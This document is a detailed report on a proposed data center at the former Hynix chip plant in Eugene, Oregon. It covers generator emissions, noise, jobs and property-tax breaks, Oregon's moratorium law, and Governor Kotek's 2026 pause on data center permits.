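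Eugene could have a long outage. In 2021 an ice storm cut power to more than 300,000 Oregonians in the Willamette Valley, some for days. Running the generators for three days would produce about 17 tons of nitrogen oxides, well within the 100-ton limit, but all of it would come from one site in west Eugene. If the winter air were stagnant, as it often is in the southern valley, the exhaust would disperse slowly.

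Total emissions depend on the size of the site and the length of the outage, but more on the equipment. Generators with full controls emit about 90 percent less than standard ones, but can cost more than $1 million each, almost twice as much. For a site with about 40 generators, the controls would add around $20 million, a small amount for a building that would probably cost over $1 billion. California, Virginia, Illinois and Washington strictly limit data centers' use of uncontrolled generators. Oregon instead offers faster permits to companies that install the controls, but no company had received one by July. Amazon told OPB that its new Oregon data centers will have the controls.

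Generators could also run when the grid is short of power but still working. Oregon's permits generally don't allow this, and DEQ fined an Amazon data center in Hermiston for breaking its permit by running an emergency generator, Philomath News reported. But the federal government has overridden such limits in other states during emergencies, five times by July this year. EWEB would have reason to want a data center to use less grid power on a cold morning. If it negotiated a deal for this, it should require the center to slow its computing or use batteries instead of running diesel generators, which would pollute the air.

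### Noise

There is much less evidence on noise. Josh Walton lives 450 feet from an Amazon data center near Umatilla, and Ehrlich compared the sound of its fans on most summer days to low-flying passenger jets. Walton said the sound is "constant and doesn't fade away." The campaign's testimony guide lists headaches, vertigo, nausea, sleep disturbances, ear pain and high blood pressure among people near data centers, and describes a hum that carries for hundreds of meters.

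Neither account includes a decibel reading. The list of symptoms comes from some neighbors' reports and doesn't show how many people have them or whether they are more common near data centers than elsewhere. Sleep loss is the most believable of these effects, because research has linked nighttime traffic and aircraft noise to poor sleep and, over many years, to heart disease, though data centers make different sounds. There is much less reason to expect vertigo or nausea.

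A data center's distance from homes probably affects how loud it sounds more than its size does. Doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels, which most people barely notice. Moving twice as far from a compact source lowers the level by about 6 decibels, although sound fades more slowly close to a very long building. A mid-sized data center next to homes could bother people more than a huge one half a mile away.

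Design also matters, and it involves a tradeoff for neighbors between water use and noise. A building that avoids evaporative cooling generally needs more fans or chillers, which run hardest on hot nights when people have their windows open. If Eugene required low water use but set no noise limit, it might get a louder building. The city could measure the existing sound at the nearest homes before construction, then set a nighttime limit there that includes low-pitched hum, which standard decibel readings understate. It could also restrict generator tests to weekday afternoons, which would be a small burden for an operator.

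## What jobs and tax revenue would it bring?

The best argument for a data center at the Hynix plant is that it would reuse a site that has been largely idle since 2008. The building and substation already exist, so a data center there would not use up farmland, which some projects planned in Hillsboro might do. A refit would employ construction workers, and the new equipment could add a billion dollars or more to the property's value.

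Supporters can also point to towns that have benefited from data centers. Washington Department of Revenue (2025) credits data center taxes in Quincy, a small farm town in central Washington, with a new high school, hospital, fire station and wastewater plant, and with sidewalks on about 80 percent of the town's streets, up from 5 percent. In Boardman, one data center company is covering more than 80 percent of a $240 million school bond, according to *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5* (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, 2026), a summary of a June hearing before the governor's advisers. Prineville's city manager, Steve Forrester, said at the same hearing that the city now receives $10 million to $12 million a year in electricity franchise fees, which utilities pay to use city streets. It received about $30,000 a month before the data centers came.

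### How many jobs, and for whom?

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. In preliminary figures from July, Wirkkala and colleagues estimated that an average future hyperscale center in Oregon, at about 50 megawatts, would support 1,200 jobs during construction and 209 once it opened. For a 30-megawatt "wholesale" center, which leases large blocks of space to big tenants, they estimated 730 jobs during construction and 46 after opening.

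Those totals include jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where workers spend their pay. Statewide, only about a quarter of the operating jobs that the researchers attribute to data centers are at the centers themselves. If the same share held for a single building, the hyperscale center would employ about 50 people and the wholesale one about 12.

Data centers employ about one person per 15,000 square feet in western Oregon and one per 7,100 in eastern Oregon. At those rates, a data center in the Hynix plant's 1.2 million square feet would employ between 80 and 170 people, which is more than Beyond Toxics' figure of 20 to 50 but fewer than the 240 implied by the Virginia ratio that Wyn Manselle cited. The Oregon count excludes contractors, so the number of people working on the site would be somewhat higher.

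The jobs pay well, averaging about $237,000 in income per direct job based on Wirkkala and colleagues' totals. *State and Local Incentives* (Albertine and Held, 2026), a presentation for the state's economic development agency, gives a similar average of $213,000 but counts 7,600 direct jobs in Oregon, nearly three times Wirkkala and colleagues' 2,630. The lower count excludes contractors, construction workers and corporate staff, which may explain part of the difference.

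Even 170 such jobs would matter much less in Eugene than in a small town. Data center operators provide about 15 percent of the jobs in Morrow County but only 0.03 percent in western Oregon. KTVZ reported that a lobbyist for the League of Oregon Cities told legislators that data centers had brought "hundreds of living-wage jobs" to communities like Prineville, Hermiston and Redmond. That is plausible and a good reason for those towns to want more data centers, but it is weak evidence of how much they would help a city of Eugene's size.

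Construction would employ more people for a shorter time, though not all of them would be local builders. Roughly a third of the economic effect that Wirkkala and colleagues attribute to data center construction comes from manufacturing servers. *Hillsboro residents push back on 'data center explosion'* (Bartholomew, 2026) reports that a carpenter who gave his name as Tino told Hillsboro's council that developers there were not offering local training. Eugene could ask for apprenticeships or local hiring in return for a tax break, but without one it would have less to bargain with.

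### What eastern Oregon says it would lose

The strongest warnings about lost revenue have come from Umatilla, whose council declared an emergency on October 20 over the governor's pause on environmental permits for data centers. Councilors argued that the pause could cost the city millions of dollars in tax revenue, OPB reported. The city also said the pause could delay money for homeowner tax relief, according to *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026). *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that $5 billion in private funding was at risk, though the city manager ruled out bankruptcy. In November, OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) reported that local governments were asking a court to lift the pause.

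A $5 billion investment would produce much less than $5 billion in revenue. The Oregon Department of Revenue, or the county itself in some larger counties, values exempt data centers every year as if their owners paid normal taxes, so readers can compare the tax a county gives up with what it gets instead. The table uses 2025 figures from *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives* (2026), a presentation by OSATCA, the state's association of county assessors.

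| | Morrow County | Umatilla County |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt data center property | $7.25 billion | $7.54 billion |
| Tax on it without exemptions | $123.6 million | $119.7 million |
| Payments companies made instead | $23.9 million | $14.2 million |
| Payments as a share of that tax | 19% | 12% |

At Umatilla County's rates, $5 billion of new property would owe about $79 million a year if fully taxed. If companies paid the same share as they do now, they would pay about $9 million, which the city would have to split with other local bodies, so "millions" is believable. Jim Doherty, a former Morrow County commissioner, told OPB that the companies pay 10 cents on the dollar and give back another 10, a total close to Morrow County's 19 percent.

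Existing data centers would continue to pay taxes during a pause on new permits. Revenue could rise without new construction as old exemptions expire. However, the assessors warn that companies often appeal their valuations at that point and that the equipment will have lost value by then.

Eugene has less at stake than a county with a small tax base, such as Morrow County. Wirkkala and colleagues found that data centers paid about 32 percent of all property taxes there but 1.2 percent in Washington County, which includes Hillsboro. Data centers paid similar amounts in the two counties, $23 million and $20.6 million, but Washington County's tax base is far larger.

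### How Hillsboro's enterprise zone works

A city, county, port or tribal government can sponsor an enterprise zone and draw its boundary. A company has to apply before it starts building, and both the sponsor and the county assessor have to approve the application. The property tax exemption covers new buildings, machinery and equipment. The company still pays tax on its land and on anything it already owned there.

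In a standard zone, the company pays no tax on the new property for three years and owes nothing in its place. Until this year, data centers could get two more years if they made a payment for schools and any other payment the sponsor negotiated. House Bill 4084 now limits data centers to three years, in addition to its temporary ban on new ones. The sponsor keeps the application fees.

A three-year exemption can remove most of the tax on servers, because they are worth the most when new and lose value quickly. Suppose a company buys servers that lose a fifth of their original value each year. Over five years, a three-year exemption would remove 80 percent of the tax on them, and a five-year exemption would remove all of it. The building lasts much longer, so the company would eventually pay tax on it for decades.

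To qualify for the tax exemption, a company generally has to create one job or increase its workforce by 10 percent, whichever is more. Hillsboro requires average pay of 102 percent of the minimum wage, or $16.62 an hour, for the first three years and 125 percent for the next two. Residents called this too low, and it is a weak condition for a large tax break, but data center workers may earn more than the required pay. If a company misses its targets, the county assessor can end the exemption and in some cases collect back taxes.

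Hillsboro received 17 applications for data center projects between March and May 2026, as companies hurried to file before the state's ban took effect. The city told residents that staff had "no discretion to deny an application" that met state law and local policy. The city also acknowledges that its council sets local policy, so the council could probably have raised some local requirements before the rush.

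### The lawsuit over Hillsboro's tax breaks

On June 22, the land use group 1000 Friends of Oregon sued Hillsboro and Washington County to cancel the tax breaks for those 17 projects. A Hillsboro councilor, the state's largest teachers' union and several farmers joined the suit. They argue that the city rushed its approvals without public notice or proper council oversight, and that staff had no authority to grant tax breaks that outlast the enterprise zone program (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court*).

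The plaintiffs in the suit say data centers will receive $84 million in tax breaks in 2026, Axios reported. Tualatin Riverkeepers, a conservation group and one of the plaintiffs, counts 284 permanent jobs at the 11 major operators receiving breaks in Washington County and puts the cost at nearly $300,000 per job. Dividing $84 million by 284 gives about $296,000, which matches the group's estimate. But this calculation assumes the companies would have built the same data centers without the breaks, and it excludes construction work and taxes paid after the exemptions end.

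Albertine and Held list only $39.1 million in data center tax breaks across all of Oregon's standard enterprise zones. The breaks have grown quickly, so their figure may be lower because it covers an earlier tax year. The gap is still large, and the court case may force someone to explain it.

Hillsboro officials did not respond to OPB's questions about the suit, but they had previously said that data centers bring economic activity and support short-term and long-term jobs. A county spokesperson said only that the county had reviewed the applications "consistent with the law."

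The plaintiffs also argue that the projects would otherwise bring property taxes to school districts short of money. But Oregon distributes most school money by a statewide formula based on the number of students, so when a district collects more local tax, its state payment falls. Tricia Mooney, Hermiston's school superintendent, told the governor's committee that a tax break mostly changes who pays for schools. A city that exempts a data center therefore passes part of the cost to taxpayers across Oregon. This weakens the claim that Hillsboro's schools lose out, but it gives the rest of the state a reason to object.

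### What the governor's advisers found

Governor Kotek's Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee released preliminary findings on September 10 that raised concerns about tax breaks, according to Baumhardt's *Governor’s data center committee raises concerns about tax breaks, water use* (2026), but did not determine whether the breaks pay for themselves. The committee was originally supposed to produce a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September. Kotek changed the assignment, and the 20-page document contained more considerations than conclusions, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026).

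The committee's final report, delivered by early December, went much further. It recommended halving tax incentives for future data centers and limiting how long they last (McNamara, 2026, *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*). Exemptions would reflect the property's expected life, so that equipment would not lose all its value before it could be taxed. Companies would also pay a school support fee equal to 30 percent of the tax they would otherwise owe. Districts can now choose between 15 and 30 percent, and Hermiston usually recommends 15 to leave local officials more room to negotiate other benefits. The Legislature would have to adopt most of these recommendations for them to take effect.

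The committee kept some tax breaks as a bargaining tool, which makes sense only if they influence where companies build. State officials told the committee that this influence was hard to prove. In *Its Time We Stop Giving Tax Breaks to Data Centers*, a presentation for the advocacy group Tax Fairness Oregon, Wiser estimated that the property tax breaks cost $450 million this year. Wiser argued that Oregon, which has no sales tax, would remain the cheapest West Coast state without them, and noted that Washington and California attract data centers without property tax breaks. Forrester believed incentives had helped close Prineville's first deals but thought Oregon could now ask for more up front.

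The example that best supports accepting data centers is Quincy, which is in Washington, a state that does not exempt them from property tax. Quincy is therefore a better argument for taxing a data center in Eugene than for giving it a tax break.

### What would one pay in Eugene?

Nobody has published a tax estimate for a data center at the Hynix plant. Whether the property lies in an enterprise zone is also unconfirmed, but this matters less while House Bill 4084 keeps new data centers out of the enterprise zone program. The state's Strategic Investment Program is still open to them and offers a partial tax exemption for up to 15 years, on terms the company negotiates with the local government.

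The table gives a rough calculation of how much the terms matter. It assumes $1 billion of new taxable property and a tax rate of $16.50 per $1,000, about what Morrow and Umatilla counties charge. Eugene's rate may differ.

| Arrangement | Payment in the first year |
|---|---|
| No exemption | $16.5 million |
| Strategic Investment Program, before negotiated fees | $4.2 million to $6 million |
| Standard enterprise zone, if it reopened on the same terms | $0 |
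| Full exemption cut by half, before any school fee | $8.3 million |

Under the Strategic Investment Program, a company pays tax on only the first $40 million to $150 million of a project's value, depending on the project's size. It also pays a community service fee of 25 percent of the tax it saves, up to $3.5 million.

Without an exemption, this one data center would pay about 80 percent as much as all the data centers in Washington County paid together. Wiser estimates that about a third of the tax Oregon's data centers avoid would otherwise go to schools. At that share, about $5.5 million of the $16.5 million would go to schools, mostly relieving the state's school budget, and the other $11 million would go to the city, the county and other local districts. The payments would shrink as the servers aged, unless the company replaced them.

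The city might also gain from electricity sales, as Prineville has. If a 100-megawatt center averaging 80 percent of capacity paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power bill would be about $42 million a year. The city would receive about $420,000 for each percent of that bill it collected, even if the building were exempt from property tax.

To allow a reliable estimate, the buyer would have to disclose the cost of the refit and the servers, and how often it expected to replace the servers. The county assessor could then apply the local tax rate and show each district's share. The city would also need to decide whether to negotiate an exemption, since a data center that paid full tax would bring in roughly three to four times as much tax revenue in its first year as one in the Strategic Investment Program.

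## What does Oregon law let a city pause?

An Oregon city can pause a type of development only after giving the state 45 days' notice, and it must put its reasons in writing and may have to defend them on appeal. The rules, in sections 197.505 to 197.540 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute Chapter 197* (2025), date from 1980 and cover moratoriums on any kind of construction or land development. Legislators declared that moratoriums can hurt property owners and disrupt other local governments' housing and economic plans, but that limited ones "may be both necessary and desirable."

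The current law does not define "moratorium," but it keeps cities from imposing one informally. A local government that makes a "pattern or practice" of delaying or withholding permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a public facilities strategy, which is a plan for managing growth when services such as water fall short. So Eugene's council could not simply tell planners to delay data center applications until it had decided what to do. In the 1990s the city of Stayton refused to consider annexing land until it had updated its inventory of buildable land. The Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals ruled that this was a moratorium under the definition then in force, according to *Moratoria*, its digest of decisions.

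Oregon's moratorium law expressly exempts a city's decision to turn down a project because it conflicts with the existing code. LUBA applied that exemption to Grants Pass, which had rejected a site plan because the streets serving the property did not meet the city's standards. Hunter's September 8 refusal was also based on the existing code, so the buyer would have little chance of successfully challenging it as a de facto moratorium.

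### Notice, a hearing and written findings

A city must notify the Department of Land Conservation and Development, the state's planning agency, at least 45 days before the final public hearing on a moratorium. It must also hold that hearing and adopt written findings that justify the pause. The law has no emergency exception, so a council cannot lawfully impose a moratorium as soon as residents ask for one. When residents asked Lane County for an "immediate" moratorium on November 3, the commissioners could not have adopted one before December 18, even if staff had sent the notice that day.

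A city can justify a moratorium by showing that new development would otherwise cause a shortage of public facilities. It must estimate how far demand would exceed capacity and how much capacity it has already committed to other projects. It must also limit the pause to the areas where the shortage would occur, and accommodate housing and economic development as much as possible when it allocates the remaining capacity.

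Eugene could not cite electricity demand to claim a shortage of public facilities, even though a hyperscale data center could add 29 percent to EWEB's sales. The law covers only facilities that belong in a city's public facilities plan, which means water, sewers and transportation.

A water shortage can justify a moratorium. LUBA has ruled that the shortage can involve treatment, storage or pipes as well as the water source, and it accepted engineering reports showing that the city of Jacksonville had too little storage. Woodburn officials cited doubts about their water supply when the council adopted a moratorium in September, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Eugene would need comparable engineering evidence from EWEB, because a data center's estimated water use can show a shortage only when compared with the utility's spare capacity.

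The other possible justification is a "compelling need." For land inside an urban growth boundary, the line around a city that limits where it can expand, the city has to find that:

- existing rules cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" from the development;
- the pause will not unreasonably restrict the supply of housing or of commercial and industrial buildings;
- other ways of achieving the same goal are unsatisfactory, with reasons;
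- the harm it would prevent outweighs the effects on other local governments, such as development moving to them;
- it has the resources to finish new rules before the pause ends.

The evidence only has to be "reasonably available," so Eugene would not need to commission years of research. But the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals has called the standard "stringent," and a moratorium can fail if its findings are careless. In an appeal described by the board (1990), the coastal city of Bandon conceded that some of its findings did not address all the criteria and that others lacked enough evidence.

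### How long a pause can last

The time limits depend on which justification the city uses.

| | Shortage of public facilities | Compelling need, urban land |
|---|---|---|
| First period | Up to six months after the city adopts a program to correct the shortage, due within 60 days | 120 days |
| Length of each extension | Up to six months | Up to six months |
| Number of extensions | Three | No stated limit |
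| Longest possible total | About 26 months | No stated limit |

Each time the city extends a moratorium, it must give the state 14 days' notice, hold another hearing, and find that the problem still exists and that the city is making reasonable progress on it. A council could in theory keep renewing a compelling-need moratorium, but showing progress would get harder each time if it still had no new rules.

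The 120-day limit does not apply to rural land, where a county has to adopt a work plan and a schedule instead. The Lane County petitioners, who wanted a pause extended to 240 days, might have been able to ask for all 240 days at once on rural land.

A city also can't correct a drafting mistake when it extends a moratorium. Portland tried to change the terms of one while extending it, and the Court of Appeals ruled in 2008 that the extension was invalid. If Eugene adopted a poor definition of "data center," it would have to start again with another 45 days' notice.

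### A timeline for Eugene

The table shows the earliest dates for a compelling-need moratorium if the city had sent its notice the day after the September 14 meeting, and if it sends one the day after the council's tentative work session on December 14. The dates are based on the council voting on the day of the final hearing and the moratorium taking effect immediately.

| Step | Notice on September 15, 2026 | Notice on December 15, 2026 |
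|---|---|---|
| Final hearing and adoption | October 30, 2026 | January 29, 2027 |
| Last day to give notice of an extension hearing | February 13, 2027 | May 15, 2027 |
| End of the 120 days | February 27, 2027 | May 29, 2027 |
| End of a six-month extension | August 27, 2027 | November 29, 2027 |

The Hynix plant would still have been protected during the three months between the two notices, because the refusal was already in place. The later dates may suit the council better, because an extended local pause on the December schedule would give Eugene about five months after the Legislature's 2027 session to adjust its own rules to any statewide moratorium.

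The city could save time by sending the notice before finishing the findings, which the law requires only by the time of adoption. But staff would still have to gather evidence and write the findings in about six weeks, including the winter holidays.

### Who can challenge a moratorium

State agencies, other local governments and people whose interests a moratorium substantially affects can ask Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) to review it. They have the usual 21 days, a deadline the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) restated in February. Unlike opponents of an ordinary zoning change, they need not have taken part in the city's hearing, so an anonymous buyer could stay silent until the council had voted before appealing.

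LUBA would decide the case from the city's record. It must accept the council's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and it doesn't test a moratorium against Oregon's statewide planning goals. But it must invalidate the moratorium if the city didn't follow the moratorium law. Circuit courts can't review a moratorium.

Even a developer who wins an appeal may wait longer than the original pause would have lasted. Columbia County adopted a 120-day moratorium on new and expanded marijuana facilities on April 29, 2015. LUBA invalidated it in *Kovash v. Columbia County* (Ryan, 2015) on September 17, 141 days later, after the county had voted for a six-month extension. A developer could ask LUBA to suspend a moratorium during the appeal, but would have to meet further legal tests.

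### What would a moratorium add to the refusal?

In late August, more than 250 organizations and individuals signed a letter asking Eugene for a moratorium on future data center construction. After the city refused the Hynix request, Jennifer Davis, executive director of Beyond Toxics, said in a news release that the city still needed a moratorium "to ensure these protections are in place" before any community was at risk, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported. Whether the city needs one depends largely on where in Eugene a developer chooses to build.

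For now, a moratorium would do little at the Hynix plant except protect the city if it lost an appeal. That protection mattered more in September, when the buyer still had time to appeal to Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA). But a different buyer could file a new request for a small web-hosting center, and planners would find that request harder to refuse.

If a buyer won, a moratorium could stop the city from accepting an application while the council changed the code. The council would have to word it carefully, because a zone verification is not a permit, and a moratorium that covered only permit applications might still leave planners answering questions like Kloos's.

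A moratorium would add much more in the parts of Eugene outside E-1, because the refusal covers only that zone. An owner in the heavy industrial zone could ask the same question about that land, and the director could permit a data center there even though the zone's list doesn't include one. Hunter could repeat her argument that the council never added data centers to any zone. But her points about workers per acre and offensive impacts would be weaker, because they come from E-1's purpose statement and because noise and exhaust are easiest to accept in the heavy industrial zone.

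A moratorium from the City Council presumably would not apply to land inside Eugene's urban growth boundary but outside the city limits. That land has its own code, which Lane County adopted and the city administers, according to Wilson (2025) in *Eugene Clean Fuels LLC v. City of Eugene*. The county's commissioners would have to adopt their own moratorium to cover it.

A moratorium would mainly protect the present council while it writes new rules, because a separate Oregon law governs when those rules apply. It would not stop a future council from allowing data centers in E-1.

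### The rule on which standards apply

Under Oregon statute 227.178, a city must judge an application by the standards in force when the applicant first submitted it. Lawyers call this the goal-post rule. It applies only if the application was complete when submitted or the applicant supplies the missing information within 180 days. If a developer applied on Monday and the council banned data centers on Tuesday, the ban would not apply to that project. According to the City of Hillsboro, its moratorium likewise did not apply to projects whose developers had already applied.

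The goal-post rule gives developers a reason to rush to apply when a council starts talking about restrictions. A moratorium limits this rush but can't prevent it, because developers can also learn of the plan from the 45 days' notice to the state. During those 45 days, a developer could submit an incomplete application and then take up to 180 days to finish it. This would gain the developer little in E-1, because the city reads the old standards as already prohibiting data centers. The risk is greater in zones where planners have not ruled.

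Kloos's July request probably did not lock in the old rules for his client. The goal-post rule covers discretionary permits, zone changes and a category of smaller decisions called limited land use decisions. In a zone verification, the city only answers a question, but a lawyer could argue that the rule applies because LUBA reviews a verification in much the same way as a limited land use decision. If that argument failed, the buyer could win at LUBA and still face any moratorium or ban the council adopted before the buyer applied to build.

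The goal-post rule might give less protection to a project that needed only a building permit, because such a permit is usually not discretionary. Its developer would generally have to show that it had spent heavily on construction before the rules changed. So if the city had agreed with Kloos that a data center needed no discretionary approval, the project might have been more exposed to a change in the code.

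### Can a city with no application show a compelling need?

An opponent could argue that Eugene cannot have a compelling need for a moratorium because nobody has applied to build a data center there.

The law does not support the argument in that form, because it refers to harm "from development in affected geographical areas" and does not require a pending application. Requiring one would also make little sense under the goal-post rule, since a city that waited for an application would be too late to stop that project.

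The Bandon dispute shows the kind of harm that can qualify. The city wanted to buy 18 acres at Coquille Point, which was zoned for houses but had valuable wildlife habitat, and it stopped residential development while it looked for money. Richardson (1991), a state appeals court judge, wrote that LUBA upheld a moratorium there. The board reasoned that a city could prove irrevocable harm by showing that the land was unusually suitable for a park and that houses would interfere with buying it. Eugene could make a similar argument about its employment land. Few sites in the city offer 200 acres and a large substation, and a data center built on one would probably occupy it for decades, even if the council later changed the code.

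The Bandon precedent is limited, though, because the zoning at Coquille Point allowed the houses, whereas Eugene's planners have said that E-1 prohibits a data center. To adopt a moratorium for E-1, the council would have to find that existing rules are inadequate to prevent the harm, less than a year after the city's planning director used them to prevent it. Kloos could quote such a finding in a later appeal. The council could reduce the problem by finding only that LUBA might read the code differently, or by relying mainly on the zones where planners have made no decision.

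The Columbia County case is a more serious obstacle. The county said it needed the pause to write zoning rules for marijuana, and that waiting until the state had finished its own rules would avoid duplicate work. Ryan replied that if zoning could prevent the harm, the county should have adopted the zoning, and that administrative convenience did not justify avoiding the normal process. She added that the county had already had about 14 months to regulate medical dispensaries, and that it still had time to write rules for recreational businesses, which could not open until January 2016.

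The same reasoning would weaken Eugene's case for a moratorium. If data centers are already illegal in E-1 and nobody has applied to build one elsewhere, the council seems to have time for an ordinary code change. Waiting for the Legislature to act in 2027 looks a lot like Columbia County's wait for state rules. Each month the council does nothing also makes its need look less compelling, and by December 14 it will have known about the Hynix request for five months.

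Eugene could answer that Columbia County knew the date when recreational businesses could first open, whereas an application for a data center could arrive any day. The city could point to the buyer's request, the large substation at a plant now for sale, and the inquiries about large loads that EWEB reported in 2025. It would also need to explain why it couldn't finish an ordinary code change before someone applied. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026), that city's findings "do not conclude" that data centers are harmful and identify only enough questions to justify studying them. Hillsboro's approach is risky because the law requires a city to show irrevocable public harm.

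Hood River would have an even harder time justifying a moratorium. Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development* reports that the council asked staff for a moratorium resolution even though a standard data center needs about 40 acres and no commercial or industrial parcel there could hold one. Eugene at least has a suitable site and a known buyer. It could probably write findings for zones outside E-1 that would survive an appeal, but a citywide moratorium copied from another city could easily fail.

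### Is there a better tool?

If councilors already know they want no large data centers, a permanent code change would serve them better than a moratorium. They could define data centers, set a size threshold and prohibit anything larger in every zone. They would not have to show a compelling need, and the rule would stay in force until a later council repealed it. They could also settle the argument over the Information Technology Services category by stating in the code whether it includes a small web host.

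Such a change doesn't have to take much longer than a moratorium. A city must send a proposed code change to the state at least 20 days before the first hearing, and the state can't require more than 35 days' notice. The city can give less notice in an emergency beyond its control. Hillsboro scheduled 62 days for its first data center amendments, from public notice on August 5 to a final council vote on October 6. On the same schedule, Eugene could start on December 15 and adopt a rule around February 15, 17 days after the earliest date for a moratorium. That would be fast for any city. Hillsboro had been discussing the subject since June, and it warned that work on housing rules might slow down because it had reassigned staff.

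Eugene used the ordinary process for its public health standards, another change to its industrial code. The council discussed the amendments on March 9, 2026, and told staff to draft an ordinance and schedule a public hearing, according to the City of Eugene. The council could give the same instruction about data centers at the December work session. If it decided against new rules, residents generally could not appeal, because state law bars appeals of most decisions not to change a code.

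Oregon's Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA) can review a permanent ban against the statewide planning goals, which require cities to keep enough land available for employers. A ban on data centers would leave the same land open to factories, laboratories and warehouses, so it would probably meet the goals. A moratorium makes more sense than a ban if councilors are undecided, or might allow some data centers and need several months to work out the conditions.

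A council in the second position could permanently require a conditional use permit for data centers. The city would review each proposal at a public hearing and could limit nighttime noise, require full exhaust controls on generators and cap summer water use. It would first need to amend its code to add clear criteria. It would then have to approve any project that met them, so conditional permits are a poor choice for a city that wants to keep data centers out. They are a good choice if the city objects mostly to noise, diesel exhaust or water use.

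EWEB could act without waiting for the council. LUBA ruled in 1996 that the utility's policy of asking for proof of a building permit before installing a water meter was not a moratorium, because it did not delay or deny development. Long contracts and minimum payments for large electricity users seem at least as legally safe. Refusing to supply water to all data centers would be much riskier, since it could amount to a moratorium without the required notice and findings.

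Eugene could also require data center developers to confirm that utility service is available before they apply for a permit, as Hillsboro planned to do. To get that confirmation, a developer would have to tell EWEB how much power and water it wanted. The city could require the developer to include those figures in its application, where neighbors could read them before any hearing.

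## What have the state and other Oregon cities done?

Governor Tina Kotek convened a committee to study data centers at the start of 2026. By October she had told the state to stop issuing permits that most large data centers need. News reports have called more than one of her actions a "moratorium," but the actions differ greatly in what they stop.

| 2026 | What Kotek did | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
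| January | Convened the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee | Nothing |
| Late July | Ended the sale of about 32 acres of state land in Salem | One proposed data center on that land |
| Early August | Endorsed moratoriums set by local governments | Nothing directly |
| September 8 | Paused requests to use state property and called for a statewide moratorium | New data centers on state land |
| October 9 | Told state regulators to pause air and water permits | Most large new data centers and expansions |

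### From endorsing local pauses to halting permits

Governor Kotek said in August that local governments were "doing the right thing in calling for a pause" (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*). Her endorsement helped them politically but not legally, since a city still has to give notice and justify its moratorium. State senator Christine Drazan, Kotek's Republican opponent in the November election, took a similar position, according to *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (Daily Tidings).

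On September 8, Kotek told a rally of several hundred people outside the Capitol that she supported a moratorium until Oregon could be sure that data center development was "done on our terms," News From The States reported. The order she issued that day, which covers state property, runs through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature acts sooner. It seems to have interrupted very little, since her office later indicated that no state agency was considering a data center on state property, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026).

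Kotek told the crowd, "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law" (KLCC, *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium*, 2026). Her office likewise said in a news release, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, that the state "currently lacks authority" to enact a statewide moratorium.

A month later, Gov. Kotek went much further in an October 9 letter to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). She told Feldon not to issue any air or water pollution permits for new data centers or expansions before July 2027. She also told DEQ to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

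Rural leaders said this measure had blindsided them. Kotek did not announce it. Oregon Rural Action, a La Grande nonprofit that wants a three-year statewide moratorium, circulated the letter four days later, on the day of the last debate in the governor's race. Amazon complained that the order came "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement." The complaint about surprise seems fair, because officials in eastern Oregon had heard Kotek say in September that she had gone as far as the law allowed.

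### What the permit pause rests on, and what it leaves alone

Kotek's office said that the permits were within DEQ's "administrative authority," OPB reported. She told the agency, which is under her control, not to issue permits that a large data center usually needs before it can be built or run, but she did not ban data centers themselves.

A city could not lawfully do the same thing by letter, but Oregon's rule against informal moratoriums does not cover state agencies. The eastern Oregon governments that went to court in November could still make the related argument that DEQ should judge an application on its pollution, whatever legislators might do next year. Kotek can answer that the pause is short and that permits issued now would let companies build under rules the state may soon replace.

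The order applies to new permits, so data centers already operating can continue, and a company that already holds its permits can presumably build. It doesn't affect projects that don't need a state permit. Large data centers need air permits mainly because of their diesel generators. Verrus, a California company that has looked at sites in the Willamette Valley, uses batteries for backup power instead, according to OPB. A center like that might not need an air permit.

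The most immediate effect was in Boardman, where Amazon's application for an air permit for a new hyperscale data center was already under review. Oregon Rural Action said 700 people had signed a petition for a public hearing on the application.

### Does it reach Eugene?

Governor Kotek's order probably applies only partly in Lane County. She wrote to DEQ, but the Lane Regional Air Protection Agency, the only local air agency in Oregon, issues air permits there. The agency could choose to follow her lead, and the state oversees its work, but a letter to DEQ's director doesn't obviously bind it. If the agency kept issuing permits while DEQ did not, the order could make Lane County more attractive to developers than the rest of the state.

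The water part of the order might not stop a project at the Hynix plant either. A data center there would most likely discharge to the city sewer under a city permit. The order would matter if the regional sewage plant had to change its own state permit to accept the discharge, but a 100-megawatt center cooled by evaporation would discharge roughly 190,000 gallons a day, which may be too little to require that. A developer who put new buildings on the vacant 120 acres might also need a state stormwater permit for the construction, while one who only refitted the existing plant might not.

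The state's pause may therefore protect the closed chip plant less than most other sites. Residents should ask the regional air agency whether it intends to follow Kotek's order, since the answer affects how much Eugene needs its own rules.

### The committee and the 2027 session

Kotek asked her seven-member advisory committee for policies that would let Oregon benefit economically from data centers while keeping utility costs, new infrastructure and environmental effects manageable. In August she also asked it to consider the question of a statewide ban. The committee held seven fact-finding meetings in nine months, published its preliminary findings in September and took public comments until October 24. Its final recommendations were due by the end of the year, and Kotek's office said they would inform a bill she planned to introduce in the 2027 session.

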